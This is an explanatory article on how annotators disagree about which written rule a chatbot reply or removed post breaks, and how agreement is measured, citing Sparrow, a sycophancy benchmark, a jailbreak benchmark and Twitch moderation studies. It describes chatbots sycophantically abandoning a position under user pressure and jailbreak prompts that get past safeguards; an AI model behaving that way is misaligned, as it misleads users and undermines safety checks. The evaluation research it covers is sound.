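# Annotator disagreement over which rule an output violates

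## Rule labels and the ways agreement on them is measured

Chatbot developers and online platforms write policies, which are lists of rules in ordinary language, and pay people to check replies and posts against them. Developers and platforms use these judgements to measure how often a system breaks the rules, to train models that do the same checking automatically, and to explain why a platform took something down. Two people can agree that a text is unacceptable but name different rules as the reason.

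Suppose a user who hasn't mentioned their age tells a chatbot about a week of headaches. The chatbot replies that "at your age" this is almost certainly tension and that the user should take 400 mg of ibuprofen twice a day. One rater rejects the reply under the rule "do not offer medical advice", and another rejects it under "do not make assumptions about the user". Both rules come from *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), which describes how DeepMind trained Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot, to follow 23 rules.

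The two raters agree completely on the verdict here but not at all on which rule they cite. The most likely explanation is that the reply breaks both rules and each rater reported the one that stood out, but comparing their verdicts or citations doesn't show this.

Raters may disagree over whether an output breaks any rule, or agree that it does and disagree over which one. These two kinds of disagreement don't necessarily increase or decrease together, and raters can agree more on the verdict than on the reasons for it. Disagreement over which rule was broken is also harder to interpret, because raters who cite different rules may interpret the rules differently, or may each have reported only some of the same faults.

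### The violated-rule set

To tell an incomplete report from a dispute, one needs a definition of the complete answer. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, give one for software agents that use tools, and it carries over to chat replies and posts. Take a policy *p* with rules *r*₁ to *r*ₘ, each with its own identifier ℓ, and a record *c* of what happened. The violated-rule set is

*S*\*(*p*, *c*) = { ℓᵢ in *p* : *c* supports a violation of *r*ᵢ }

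It is the set of policy rules that the output violates, based on the record. If the output violates none, the set is empty.

The contents of the set depend heavily on what "supports" means. Feng and colleagues note that a rule against attempting an operation and a rule against completing it can give different results for the same failed tool call. They also assess only the agent's own behaviour, so a malicious request from a user does not by itself add anything to the set. The set is always relative to one policy, so the same record can produce a different set under different rules.

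A policy with *M* rules allows 2ᴹ possible sets of violated rules, which is more than eight million for Sparrow's 23 rules. A verdict of acceptable or unacceptable shows only whether the set is empty. Two annotators who choose the same set therefore always give the same verdict, but two who both answer "unacceptable" could each have chosen any set except the empty one.

The definition works less well where a rule's wording supports two readings, because the record alone then can't show whether a case meets it. It also works less well for outputs that seem plainly bad but fit no specific rule. Policy writers usually cover these with a catch-all rule. Sparrow's policy, for example, has a broad rule against hateful or harassing language for cases that the narrower harassment rules miss. In *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an "incivility" category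 for the same purpose when annotators labelled 4,583 moderated comments from the streaming site Twitch. They told annotators to use it both for miscellaneous offences and for comments where they could find no reason for the moderation. The label therefore doesn't distinguish comments that break an unwritten rule from those that may break none.

### Three ways of asking

A rule-level label is a judgement about whether an output breaks a particular written rule. Researchers collect these labels in three main formats, and each loses a different part of the set of rules the output violates.

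The most direct format is a yes/no question for each rule. In Sparrow's main data collection, a participant saw one rule, held a conversation meant to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether it had. This gives a clear answer about that rule but leaves the other 22 unjudged. For one comparison, Glaese and colleagues had raters re-judge 1,078 dialogues against every rule. To avoid fatigue, each rater judged at most five rules per dialogue, and two raters independently judged each pairing of dialogue and rule. Every rule is covered, but the full list for any dialogue combines several people's answers. It is therefore impossible to tell whether a single rater would have cited both rules against the headache reply, or would have treated the remark about age as part of the bad medical advice. Asking about a specific rule may also affect the answer, since a rater asked directly about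 assumptions could notice one that they would never have raised unasked. And when Glaese and colleagues reduced the answers to "break" or "follow", they discarded the "unsure" ratings, which probably include many of the cases where people would differ most.

A simpler format asks the rater to choose only the main rule, which hides any other violations. The original critic in *LEDGE* (2026), a study of systems that check and correct their own generated images, could name one error from four types, keep the image, or refer it for review. More than a quarter of the failures in the training set (367 of 1,339) needed two edits, including about half of those in which the image showed the wrong number of objects. Chat replies are very different from images, and the share with multiple faults will vary by policy, but a single label hides additional faults in both. Human raters who see the same two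 violations will also appear to disagree if they rank them differently.

The third format, which Moon and colleagues used, lets raters select all the rules that apply. It comes closest to asking for the violated-rule set, but an unticked rule is ambiguous. The rater may have considered it and found no violation, or may have stopped reading the list after finding something to tick. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, compare the first case to an aircraft engineer's inspection checklist, where most boxes should stay empty and an empty box is informative. Raters may or may not treat a long policy that way. In the Twitch data, 98% of the comments on which all three annotators gave identical answers carried a single label. This could be because most of those comments broke only one rule or because the annotators tended to stop at one, and the labels are consistent with both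 explanations.

Some studies have the judge score an output before listing the rules it breaks. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots give in to users under social pressure. Its automated judge first scores a conversation from 1 (a pass) to 4. In a second pass, with the score fixed, it lists the broken rules, and the list is empty exactly when the score is 1. Scoring first stops a long list of minor breaches from inflating the severity. However, disagreement over whether a conversation passes also forces disagreement over the rules, because a judge who gives 1 lists no rules and so shares none with a judge who gives 2, however similarly they read the conversation.

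### Measures of agreement

Let three annotators apply the select-all format to one output, under a policy that contains rules A and B. The first gives {A}, the second {A, B} and the third {B}. The common measures give these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the verdict | no set is empty | complete |
| Exact match | are all three sets identical? | no |
| Partial match | is any rule in all three sets? | no |
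| Mean pairwise Jaccard overlap | (1/2 + 1/2 + 0) / 3 | 1/3 |
| Majority vote | two votes for A, two for B | {A, B} |

Moon and colleagues define exact match and partial match in this way for three annotators, and report each as a share of all items. Exact match fails if one annotator cites a single extra rule. Partial match is more lenient, but it requires at least one rule that every annotator cites, which becomes harder to satisfy as annotators are added. The example would pass with only the first two annotators, but it fails once the third is added, even though the second and third agree about B.

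Majority vote is a way of producing a final label rather than a measure of agreement. Moon and colleagues keep every rule that at least two of three annotators chose. In the example this gives {A, B}, a set that only one annotator gave. The result can also be a set that nobody gave, as when {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} combine into {A, B, C}. That may be the right outcome if the aim is to recover the full set of violated rules from incomplete reports. But if the annotators meant their shorter lists, the vote has added a violation to each list that the annotator didn't intend. Moon and colleagues dropped the roughly 3% of comments where the three annotators chose three different rules, since no rule had two votes, so a model trained on the remaining comments gets no examples of the most disputed cases.

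Jaccard overlap gives partial credit by dividing the number of rules two annotators both cite by the number that either cites. It is harsh on short lists. Pulipaka and colleagues note that two annotators who agree on the main violation can score as low as 0.5 because one of them added a secondary rule. To score a model's answers, Feng and colleagues use a similar but more lenient measure, which divides twice the number of shared rules by the combined length of the two lists. This gives the same pair 2/3 and the three-annotator example an average of 4/9.

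When neither rater in a pair cites a rule, Jaccard overlap is zero divided by zero, so these pairs need a convention. Pulipaka and colleagues report one average that counts them as full agreement and another that leaves them out. The first includes agreement that an output is compliant, so it rises when a sample contains many compliant outputs. They also report a conditional version restricted to pairs of raters who gave the same severity score. Of the three, this comes closest to measuring disagreement over which rule was violated directly, but it excludes the conversations on which raters differed most.

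Another option is to compare answers rule by rule and count how often two annotators give the same yes or no. Menzner and Leidner show that this inflates agreement on long policies, because two annotators who both leave a rule unticked count as agreeing about it. If three annotators choose {A}, {A, B} and {B}, agreement is 33% when the policy contains only A and B. If the policy has 23 rules and nobody ticks the other 21, agreement rises to 94%, even though the annotators still disagree just as much about A and B.

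Chance-corrected measures try to remove agreement of this cheap sort. Cohen's kappa does it for two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha extends to any number. The audio-labelling study *What is the ground truth?* (2021) chose alpha because it copes with more than two annotators per item and with gaps in the data. Its formula is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how much annotators differ on the same item. Expected disagreement is how much two answers drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. Alpha is 1 when annotators never differ, 0 when they differ as much as randomly drawn answers would, and negative when they differ more.

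Suppose two raters check 100 replies against the medical-advice rule. Each flags five replies as violations, and they have two of these in common. They give the same answer on 94 replies, so the observed disagreement is 0.06. Only 5% of all answers are "yes", so two answers drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Alpha is about 1 − 0.06/0.095, or 0.37. Alpha is a better guide than the 94% agreement to whether these raters can identify bad medical advice, since they agreed on two of the eight replies that either of them flagged.

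Alpha for the verdict is undefined when a collection contains only rejected outputs and every annotator confirms every rejection, because observed and expected disagreement are both zero. Measuring agreement on the verdict then requires a sample that includes acceptable outputs, but annotators can still differ on which rule each rejected output violates.

For lists of rules, alpha requires a distance between two sets. Researchers often use Jaccard distance or MASI, which lowers the Jaccard overlap slightly when one set contains the other and more when each set has something the other lacks. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) identifies choosing a distance and interpreting the result as the main obstacles to using alpha on complex labels.

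The model of chance matters at least as much. Menzner and Leidner work through four news sentences that three annotators labelled with any of 31 types of bias. Raw rule-by-rule agreement is 0.91. It falls to 0.23 when corrected using the observed frequency of each label, which is nearly how alpha corrects for chance. A fixed chance level of one half gives 0.83, and Gwet's AC1 gives 0.90. Four sentences are too few to support conclusions about bias annotation, but the spread comes from the formulas and would not go away with more data. With labels this rare, AC1 could not have fallen below 0.83 however the annotators had distributed them. The results also depend on the list of labels. Annotators never used 20 of the 31 types, and deleting those types leaves the 0.23 unchanged but lowers AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65.

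Some coefficients also assume that each item has one true label. Menzner and Leidner tested a variant of kappa that treats multiple labels as a sign of uncertainty. In simulations where every annotator gave identical answers, it averaged between 0.04 and 0.38. For outputs that break several rules, such a coefficient would indicate severe disagreement even when annotators agree completely.

Fixed thresholds for alpha are hard to defend. *A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.77 with MASI distance, which is below the minimum of 0.8 that Krippendorff set in 1980 but above the 0.7 that Artstein and Poesio later suggested as a more reasonable goal. An alpha for rule labels means little unless the distance, the chance model and the length of the policy are also reported, and it is safest to compare two values only when all three match.

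### What a rule-citing critic is

A rule-citing critic is a model that reads an output, flags it if it is faulty and cites the written rule it breaks. Sparrow's developers built a similar model, a classifier that takes a dialogue and one rule and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke that rule. Running the classifier on every rule gives a list. *AdaGuard* is a guard model, which checks inputs, outputs or agent actions against a safety policy. It writes a short analysis and then produces the list directly.

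Such a critic is usually trained on a rejected output, a corrected version and the cited rule. For the headache reply, the corrected version might suggest seeing a doctor and say nothing about the user's age. This removes both faults, so the correction fits either citation equally well. If the cited rule is the one on medical advice, a critic that learns from the example may come to treat the words "at your age" as a sign of medical advice. Citation errors therefore harm the critic in a way that the corrected text doesn't reveal. Feng and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by pairing each example with the complete list of violated rules, and by adding variants that keep the policy fixed but change recorded facts, such as whether the agent refused a request or carried it out.

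*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a similar gap in training with critiques, where a weaker model criticises a stronger model's answers and the stronger model revises them. To be kept, a critique had to lead to a correct revision and pass a separate relevance check, because even when the revision was correct, the critique might be vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement. By the same reasoning, a good rewrite is weak evidence that the critic cited the right rule.

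The choice of which rule to cite matters first to whoever must revise the output. An editor told only about the medical-advice rule could remove the dose and add a referral to a doctor but leave the invented age in place, while one told only about the assumptions rule could delete three words and keep the dose. Vague criticism can also lead to bad revisions. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) describes a case in which a critic advised adding citations to academic studies and the model doing the revision made things up. The developers of a competing critic chose this case and four others themselves, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

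The choice of rule also matters to anyone who wants to contest the verdict, because a wrong citation will lead them to prepare the wrong argument. Sparrow's medical rule permits discussion of general questions about biology and medicine, so someone defending the headache reply under that rule would have to argue that the advice was general. Under the rule on assumptions, they would have to show where in the conversation the user gave an age.

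## Experiments in which raters judge chatbot replies against named rules

DeepMind built the chatbot Sparrow in 2022 from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. How often Sparrow broke its 23 rules is a poor guide to the chatbots of 2026, but its rating experiment is more relevant because it compared how well people agree about the same dialogues when they apply narrow rules and when they apply a broad one.

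### Narrow rules and a broad one

For this comparison, Glaese and colleagues used the 1,078 re-judged dialogues, which came from a prompted Chinchilla rather than the trained Sparrow. In 538 of them, participants tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule. In the other 540, they tried to make it break a general rule, "do not make statements that could be considered harmful", and their instructions listed the specific harm rules as examples. Some dialogues used a prompt that made the chatbot less careful, so violations were easier to provoke.

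The researchers merged the answers about specific harms into one answer on whether the dialogue broke any of those rules. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for the merged answer (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general harm rule on the same dialogues (0.29 to 0.46).

The 0.53 measures agreement on whether the chatbot broke a rule, not which one, since a rater who reports a threat and one who reports an insult both count as answering "yes". Glaese and colleagues show agreement for each rule only in a plot. They describe it as middling for the general harm rule and low for some subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions. They suggest that better instructions, more training or interactive methods such as debate might raise agreement.

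The higher figure for specific rules has at least three possible causes. Narrow wording may be easier to apply, and the merged question also draws on more judgements per dialogue and on more people. Each dialogue received two judgements on each of 23 rules, or 46 in total, and nobody judged more than five rules per dialogue, so each dialogue needed at least ten raters. By contrast, each answer about general harm came from one person.

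The third possible cause is how often raters say "yes". Suppose two raters each misjudge 10% of dialogues, independently of each other. Alpha is 0.39 if one dialogue in ten breaks the rule and 0.53 if two in ten do, though the raters are equally accurate in both cases. A question that covers many rules will tend to get more "yes" answers than a question about one, so part of the gap could arise even if people read the rules equally consistently. Rarity may also explain some of the trouble with microaggressions. In the larger set of ratings that DeepMind used for training, 10% of the ratings on that rule reported a violation, compared with 41% for the rule about claiming feelings or opinions.

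Careless rating is a less likely explanation for the disagreement that remained. The raters were native English speakers in the United Kingdom with at least an undergraduate degree. They practised on five to ten tasks with the correct answers explained, and Glaese and colleagues kept data only from those who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. The researchers attribute the disagreement to missing knowledge or context and to ambiguous or underspecified requirements.

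Both alphas also exclude the "unsure" ratings, so agreement across all the ratings was probably lower.

Narrow rules also miss some harms. Glaese and colleagues found harms that none of the specific rules covered in at least 19 (3.4%) of 566 dialogues in which participants probed the general rule. All involved misinformation or information hazards, such as revealing private or dangerous information. Participants were looking for harm, so this is not the rate in ordinary use. A rater who has only the specific rules must either pass such a dialogue or stretch a rule to fit it. If two raters stretch different rules, their disagreement will seem to be about what the rules mean, but its cause is that no rule covers the case.

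### A classifier that reads one rule at a time

The rule ratings were also used to train Sparrow's rule classifier, which takes a rule as part of its input and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the chatbot followed it. This lets a single model learn from the ratings on all the rules.

To test whether this helps, Glaese and colleagues trained two classifiers on the 538 dialogues that targeted specific rules, holding back 30% for testing. One took a dialogue and a rule as input, while the other took only the dialogue and learned to predict whether it was safe or unsafe, with unsafe meaning that it broke any rule. When the two human raters disagreed, the researchers recorded a violation.

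They scored both classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen rule-breaking dialogue above a randomly chosen compliant one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The classifier that was given the rule scored 0.85, and the general one scored 0.77. With half the training data, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69, so the classifier given the rule still outperformed the general one trained on all the data.

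This is a good argument for collecting rule-level labels even when a developer only wants a verdict. It is weakened somewhat because the test set had only about 160 dialogues and the two classifiers were also built differently. The one that was given the rule generated its answer as text, as language models normally do, while the general one used a newly added output layer.

The test also gives no evidence that the classifier picks the right rule. Glaese and colleagues measured whether a dialogue broke any rule by taking the highest probability the classifier gave any single rule. A classifier that gives the insult rule a probability of 1 therefore gets full credit on a dialogue that contains only a threat.

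Attributing a violation to the wrong rule would make a rule-citing critic's answer wrong, but it would have little effect on Sparrow's scores. When Sparrow had several candidate replies, it scored each one by multiplying the estimated probabilities that the reply followed each rule and taking a root of the product, so swapping the estimates for two rules would not change the score. During reinforcement learning, the reward used an average over the rules, which is nearly as insensitive to a swap.

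Counting a dialogue as a violation whenever either rater said so recovers violations that one rater overlooked, but it also keeps every false positive. A classifier trained on these labels learns the broader of the two raters' readings of each rule, and how much broader depends on how much they disagreed about that rule.

### When severity decides which rules raters can cite

Raters in the study by Pulipaka and colleagues had to choose among rules, which brings the experiment closer to rule attribution. Three annotators labelled 50 ten-turn conversations under seven rules on sycophancy and three on "calibrated validation", in which the chatbot acknowledges the user's feelings without distorting them or taking over the user's decisions.

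The rules differ only slightly from one another. In the researchers' running example, a team lead wants to complain about a colleague who missed a deadline. The chatbot breaks the rule on resisting pressure if it first says there is no evidence of intent, then calls the delay deliberate because the user insists. It breaks the rule on judging independently if it accepts the accusation from the outset because the user is senior. Calling the colleague malicious breaks the rule on proportionate assessments, and drafting a demand for dismissal breaks the rule on proportionate actions. Ignoring the user's frustration breaks one of the validation rules, and calling the user "traumatized" breaks another.

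Annotators' lists of broken rules overlapped little. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.229 for sycophancy and 0.301 for validation, excluding pairs in which neither annotator cited a rule. Among pairs who gave the same severity score, it was 0.828 and 0.846. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the low figures to the Jaccard measure, which penalizes small differences heavily when lists are short, and to disagreements over severity, which carry over into the choice of rules. They conclude that annotators who agree on the score largely agree on the rules.

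The published numbers allow a check on how many pairs that conclusion covers. Let *f* be the share of pairs who agreed on severity, and *m* the average overlap among the rest. If both averages come from the same pairs, then for sycophancy

0.229 = 0.828*f* + (1 − *f*)*m*

Overlap can't be negative, so *f* is at most 0.229/0.828, or 28%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 36% for validation. Yet the annotators gave identical severity scores in 53 to 55% of all pairs.

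Both can be true because the measure leaves out some pairs. About 80 of the 150 pairs agreed on severity. For sycophancy, both annotators must have passed the conversation in at least 53 of those, so at most about 27 pairs agreed that it had failed and how badly. For validation, both must have passed it in at least 41, so at most about 39 agreed on a failing score. These counts are approximate because some of the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 150. Each conversation can contribute three pairs, so the 0.828 could come from as few as nine conversations.

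The high overlap therefore describes a minority of the pairs that cited any rule. Whether the other pairs disagreed about rules depends on how they disagreed about severity. If one annotator passed a conversation and the other failed it, their cited rules could not overlap, and the dispute was about the verdict. If one scored it 2 and the other 3, both had to cite at least one rule and could cite the same one. The published averages mix these two cases. Averaging over all pairs in which both annotators failed the conversation, whatever their scores, would separate them.

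Comparing only pairs of annotators who gave equal scores also selects pairs who probably noticed the same fault. An annotator who sees only an overgenerous compliment will tend to give a mild score and cite the rule on proportionate assessments, while one who sees the chatbot abandon its position will tend to give a worse score and cite the rule on pressure. Their severity scores then differ because they saw different violations, which is the reverse of the researchers' explanation. Giving every annotator the same severity score and asking only which rules the reply violates would test this. Without such a test, 0.83 is an optimistic estimate of how well people would agree on rules if the severity were already settled.

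Agreement also varied widely between rules. Annotators gave the same yes-or-no answer in 97.3% of pairs for stating the answer clearly, 75.7% for resisting pressure, 73.0% for judging independently and 66.2% for representing the user's account accurately. These figures are not corrected for chance, so a rule that annotators rarely cite will score well. Agreement was 91.9% for the rule on updating a position when new evidence arrives, and the automated judge recorded no breaches of that rule in the main evaluation of eight chatbots. The low figures are more informative. Judging independently and resisting pressure differ only in whether the chatbot had already taken a position, which may be unclear if its first reply was hesitant.

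The automated judge matched the human reference better than the annotators matched one another. Its overlap with the reference was 0.448 for sycophancy and 0.312 for validation. The reference combined the labels of three people, which removes some of the quirks that lower the overlap between any two of them, so the judge's closer match doesn't make it more reliable than a person. On a separate set of conversations labelled by a single annotator, its overlap was 0.369 for sycophancy and 0.278 for validation.

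### Scoring the reasons before the verdict

Raters can also judge the reasons for a verdict first and leave the verdict itself to a formula. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tests chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Raters give each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for legitimization (how far it treats a harmful act as acceptable) and one for enablement (how far it helps the user carry out the act). A separate document gives the rules for converting the two scores into a verdict, with different thresholds for different kinds of hazard.

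These raters, unlike the annotators of the sycophancy conversations, score the components without first deciding whether the response is a violation. They can therefore disagree about whether it is a violation and still agree on the reasons.

The method also reveals disagreements that a shared verdict would hide. For example, a response might condemn an attack in its first line and then give instructions. One rater might score it 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement. Another, who finds the condemnation perfunctory and the instructions too vague to use, might give it 2 for legitimization and 0 for enablement. If the hazard's threshold counts a 2 on either component as a violation, both raters find a violation, but on different components.

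Maple and colleagues say the benefit of separate scores is this visibility, and they warn against treating it as evidence that the scores are more reliable. Their earlier annotation exercises used different responses, reviewers and instructions, so a comparison couldn't isolate the effect of splitting the judgement. Human raters agreed more than the team had expected, but the team still plans a more reliable rating process for version 1.1.

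Clear refusals add to agreement on approval and assistance without testing how raters tell the two apart, because they score 0 on both by rule. Only 18.65% of responses were unsafe even under attack, so a sample with those proportions would probably contain many clear refusals. Agreement on responses that at least one rater considers a violation would be a better measure of whether people can separate approval from assistance.

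### Disagreement over which rule applies

A rater has to decide whether a rule applies to a conversation before deciding whether a reply breaks it. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology made this first decision for 94 messages that users had sent to chatbots about their mental health. They recorded each message's category, its severity, and which of four checks a reply would have to meet. These labels describe the users' messages, so they cover which rules were relevant but not which rules any reply broke.

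| Judgement about the message | Same answer, out of 94 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Reply must include a crisis resource | 80 | 0.589 |
| Reply must refer the user to a professional | 76 | 0.501 |
| Limits on medication advice apply | 93 | 0.883 |
| Ban on reinforcing self-harm or disordered eating applies | 85 | 0.723 |
| Category, from seven options | 81 | 0.793 |
| Severity | 59 | 0.512 |

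Kappa was lowest for the two checks that refer to severity. One requires a crisis resource if the severity is "crisis" or the conversation concerns self-harm, and the other requires a referral if the severity is at least moderate. The clinicians agreed more often on the remaining two checks, which don't mention severity. This fits the idea that disagreement about severity leads to disagreement about rules, but the kappa values for referral and medication are fragile because only 14 messages counted as not needing a referral and only five raised the medication check.

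But severity can't account for all of the disagreement. Lyu and colleagues count 41 of the 94 messages as agreed. If that means the clinicians gave identical answers on every line of the table, they differed somewhere on the other 53. They split on severity on 35 messages, so on at least 18 they agreed on severity but disagreed about the category or the checks. They split on category on only 13, so on at least five they disagreed only about which checks applied.

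At least one of the disputes, over a message about self-injury, arose because the rule didn't say whether "self-harm" included injury without suicidal intent. One clinician settled this in writing, deciding that such messages would require a crisis resource and that messages about disordered eating would not. A clearer rule can remove this kind of dispute, but it will help less when two people understand the rule the same way and disagree about whether a user's distress is mild or moderate.

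Lyu and colleagues settled most of the disagreements by seniority. For 52 of the 94 messages, they used the more experienced clinician's label, under a procedure agreed in advance, and they settled one more in a meeting. When they repeated their analyses with the other clinician's labels, no conclusion changed direction and the largest shift was 9.8 percentage points, so their findings are fairly robust to the choice of clinician. However, a model trained on the final labels would still learn one person's view wherever the two had differed, and nothing in the data would mark those messages as disputed.

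In the same study, a model could identify the relevant fact and still cite the wrong rule. Lyu and colleagues gave the four checks to Llama-3.3-70B, an old model by 2026 standards, and asked which of them a reply failed. Of 65 replies that already contained 988 or 911, the American crisis and emergency numbers, it marked 55 as lacking a crisis resource. When asked in a separate prompt whether those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, it answered yes for 54. Having it write out its reasons before answering only reduced the number of replies it marked wrongly from 55 to 54.

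The model may have judged whether the crisis check was relevant to the conversation instead of whether the reply had failed it. Human raters could make the same mistake when a form asks only which rules are "involved". The researchers tested one model with one main prompt, so the rate of 55 in 65 may not hold for other judges.

They compared this judge with a system that uses the same model only to extract facts and then applies the checks by fixed logic. The two agreed on the final outcome for 104 of 294 conversations. They agreed 95.2% of the time on the medication check and 48.6% on the crisis check. The judge gave the same answers in three identical runs, so random variation in its output can't explain the gap. On 81 messages where the clinicians considered the crisis check irrelevant, the judge wrongly raised it 23 times, while the fixed-logic system, which depends on the extracted facts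 being correct, did so 39 times.

### Small panels, researchers' own rules and targeted probing

All of the agreement figures come from only a few people per item. Two clinicians, both members of the research team, labelled the mental-health messages, and three annotators labelled the conversations about sycophancy. With three annotators, each person takes part in two of the three pairwise comparisons, so one unusual reader can move the average considerably. Pulipaka and colleagues found that weighted kappa for sycophancy severity ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the three annotators. The Sparrow study used a much larger pool, but only two people answered each question. Two answers are not enough to distinguish a rule that divides people evenly from one that most people read the same way and a few read differently.

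The researchers who ran these experiments also helped write the rules. DeepMind's researchers based Sparrow's rules on published work on harmful language, with help from an in-house lawyer on those about legal, medical and financial advice. They also wrote the practice tasks and reference answers, so the agreement they measured partly reflects how well raters had learned the researchers' interpretation. Lyu and colleagues drafted their four checks from published guidelines, and the clinicians then corrected and finalised them. Short rule lists from a single team probably contain fewer overlaps and contradictions than a policy that many people have amended over several years, so raters may well agree less when they apply such a policy.

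Another limitation of Sparrow's main data is that the participants who judged the conversations knew which rule to look for. The headline result, that the trained Sparrow broke the target rule in 8% of these conversations, depends on their judgements. Naming the rule also changed which violations participants elicited. When Glaese and colleagues had other people re-rate the dialogues, they found that participants who aimed at a specific rule had elicited violations of it more often than those who aimed at harm in general. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which people rarely thought to try even though the instructions listed it.

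Pulipaka and colleagues also built each sycophancy scenario around one target rule, which the chatbot under test never saw. They made two versions of each scenario and preferred the one on which a particular chatbot failed. How often each rule appears in the data therefore depends on the design as much as on what chatbots tend to do wrong.

Reviewers of ordinary replies are not told which rule to check. If people rarely think of financial advice when looking for harm, they may also overlook it when looking for violations. Two reviewers could then list different violations even if they would give the same answers when asked about each rule directly.

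## Studies in which annotators name the rule behind a removed post

Researchers can show annotators posts that a platform has removed and ask them to choose from a list the rule each post broke, without hinting at which rule to look for. Some of the disagreement is about whether a post broke any rule at all, rather than which one, even though a moderator has already acted on every post.

The Twitch study by Moon and colleagues has the most detailed figures. Over nearly two weeks in August and September 2022, they collected comments from popular channels that were followed by a ban or a timeout (a temporary ban). They left out comments moderated within a second, since a bot had probably acted. For the labels, they grouped 329 rules from streamers' channels into 15 categories, such as begging, game spoilers and telling the streamer what to do.

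Grouping rules takes judgement. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), three coders sorted the rules of Reddit communities into types and reached a kappa of 0.65. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), two experts reached 0.75 when sorting the parts of moderation policies by type, and 0.76 when classifying how the parts relate, for example whether one overrides another. Both groups read only the rules, so some of the uncertainty in a rule label exists before anyone looks at a post.

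### What context changed

Moon and colleagues hired three annotators who each spent at least ten hours a week on live-streaming platforms. The annotators labelled every comment in three stages and could choose several categories each time. They first saw only the user's last message before the ban or timeout, then the chat from the preceding two minutes, and finally a video clip as well.

| Share of 4,583 comments | Comment alone | Chat log added | Video added |
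|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 39.7% | 41.1% | 40.7% |
| Partial match | 54.1% | 75.0% | 75.2% |
| Some category has at least two votes | 96.9% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

The chat log raised partial match by 21 percentage points but exact match by only 1.4, and the video made almost no difference. Context mostly led all three annotators to share a category without giving the same list. Between the comment-only stage and the last stage, the number of comments with this result rose from 660 to 1,583, while the number on which only two annotators shared a category fell from 1,959 to 1,035.

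Part of this increase could be due to chance, because longer lists are more likely to overlap. Suppose three annotators pick at random from four plausible categories for a comment. If each picks one, all three choose the same category 6% of the time. If each picks two, at least one category appears on all three lists 47% of the time, but the lists are identical only 3% of the time. Partial match does not correct for this chance overlap, and the Twitch figures follow a similar pattern.

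Besides improving the overlap between annotators' lists of rules, context helped them agree on whom a comment was aimed at. When most annotators had labelled a comment as harassment, Moon and colleagues compared their answers about its target. The share of these comments with no agreed target fell from 28.5% to 6.1% across the stages, which longer lists of rules can't explain.

The chat log also led annotators to judge two minutes of a user's behaviour instead of a single message. With the log, the number of comments labelled as breaking a rule on which language to use rose from 43 to 311. A message's language is usually obvious from the message itself, so most likely these users had broken the rule earlier and their last message was harmless. Users have more opportunities to break a rule in two minutes than in one message, so some of the longer lists may be correct.

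### Comments that break several rules

If three lists share a category but aren't identical, at least one of them must contain two or more categories. So for each of the 1,583 comments at the last stage, which make up 35% of the data, at least one annotator cited more than one rule.

The annotators almost never gave identical lists of more than one rule. Since 98% of the exact matches had a single rule, only about 37 comments received such lists. Adding these to the 1,583 gives about 1,620 comments on which all three annotators shared a rule and at least one cited several. They agreed on the full list for about 2% of these.

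This is fairly strong evidence that annotators can agree on one violation and still disagree about the full list of rules violated. It doesn't show whose list was right. A single annotator who habitually ticked an extra category could have produced most of the 1,583 mismatches, and so could two who stopped after finding one violation. Knowing how many categories each annotator chose would help distinguish these explanations.

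Annotators can disagree in a similar way when they label topics. In *On Detecting Policy-Related Political Ads*, Sosnovik, Kessi and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to label 4,465 advertisements from the 2022 French election with any of 26 policy areas or "other". Three annotators labelled each advertisement, and on about 16% of the advertisements no two annotators shared a category. Of the advertisements with a majority category, 30% had more than one.

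The two lead researchers also labelled 431 of the advertisements themselves. Their agreement with the workers' majority labels was lower when an advertisement had more than two categories:

| Policy area | Kappa, one or two categories | Kappa, more than two |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Human rights | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| International affairs | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Economy | 0.47 | 0.04 |

Kappa also fell in the other five areas. Sosnovik and colleagues found that workers often listed only some of the categories the researchers had listed, and suggest that the workers moved on once they had found a few. This supports the worry that an unticked box may mean only that the annotator had stopped looking. However, part of the drop could come from how the advertisements were grouped. If the count included categories listed by either the workers or the researchers, disagreement itself would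 push an advertisement into the group with more than two categories.

An advertisement can also touch on many topics without anyone having to decide whether it did something wrong. The parallel therefore helps explain how people fill in long lists, but is of little use for understanding how they interpret rules.

### Comments that fit no rule

Moon and colleagues used "incivility" as a catch-all category for both miscellaneous offences and comments with no apparent reason for the moderation, but the published counts list the two groups separately. After the vote, 32.9% of the labelled comments had no identifiable reason when annotators saw the comment alone. This fell to 8.5% with the chat log and 7.5% with the video. Another 11.5% were other kinds of incivility at the last stage, so annotators could not identify a reason for nearly two in five of the comments in the catch-all category.

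One user was banned after writing "My mum said she wants to marry you", and another after saying that they were 11 and really sad. The second ban may have been for the user's age, which none of the 15 categories covers. Moon and colleagues suggest that some of the unexplained cases are moderators' mistakes and that in others the offence happened more than two minutes earlier.

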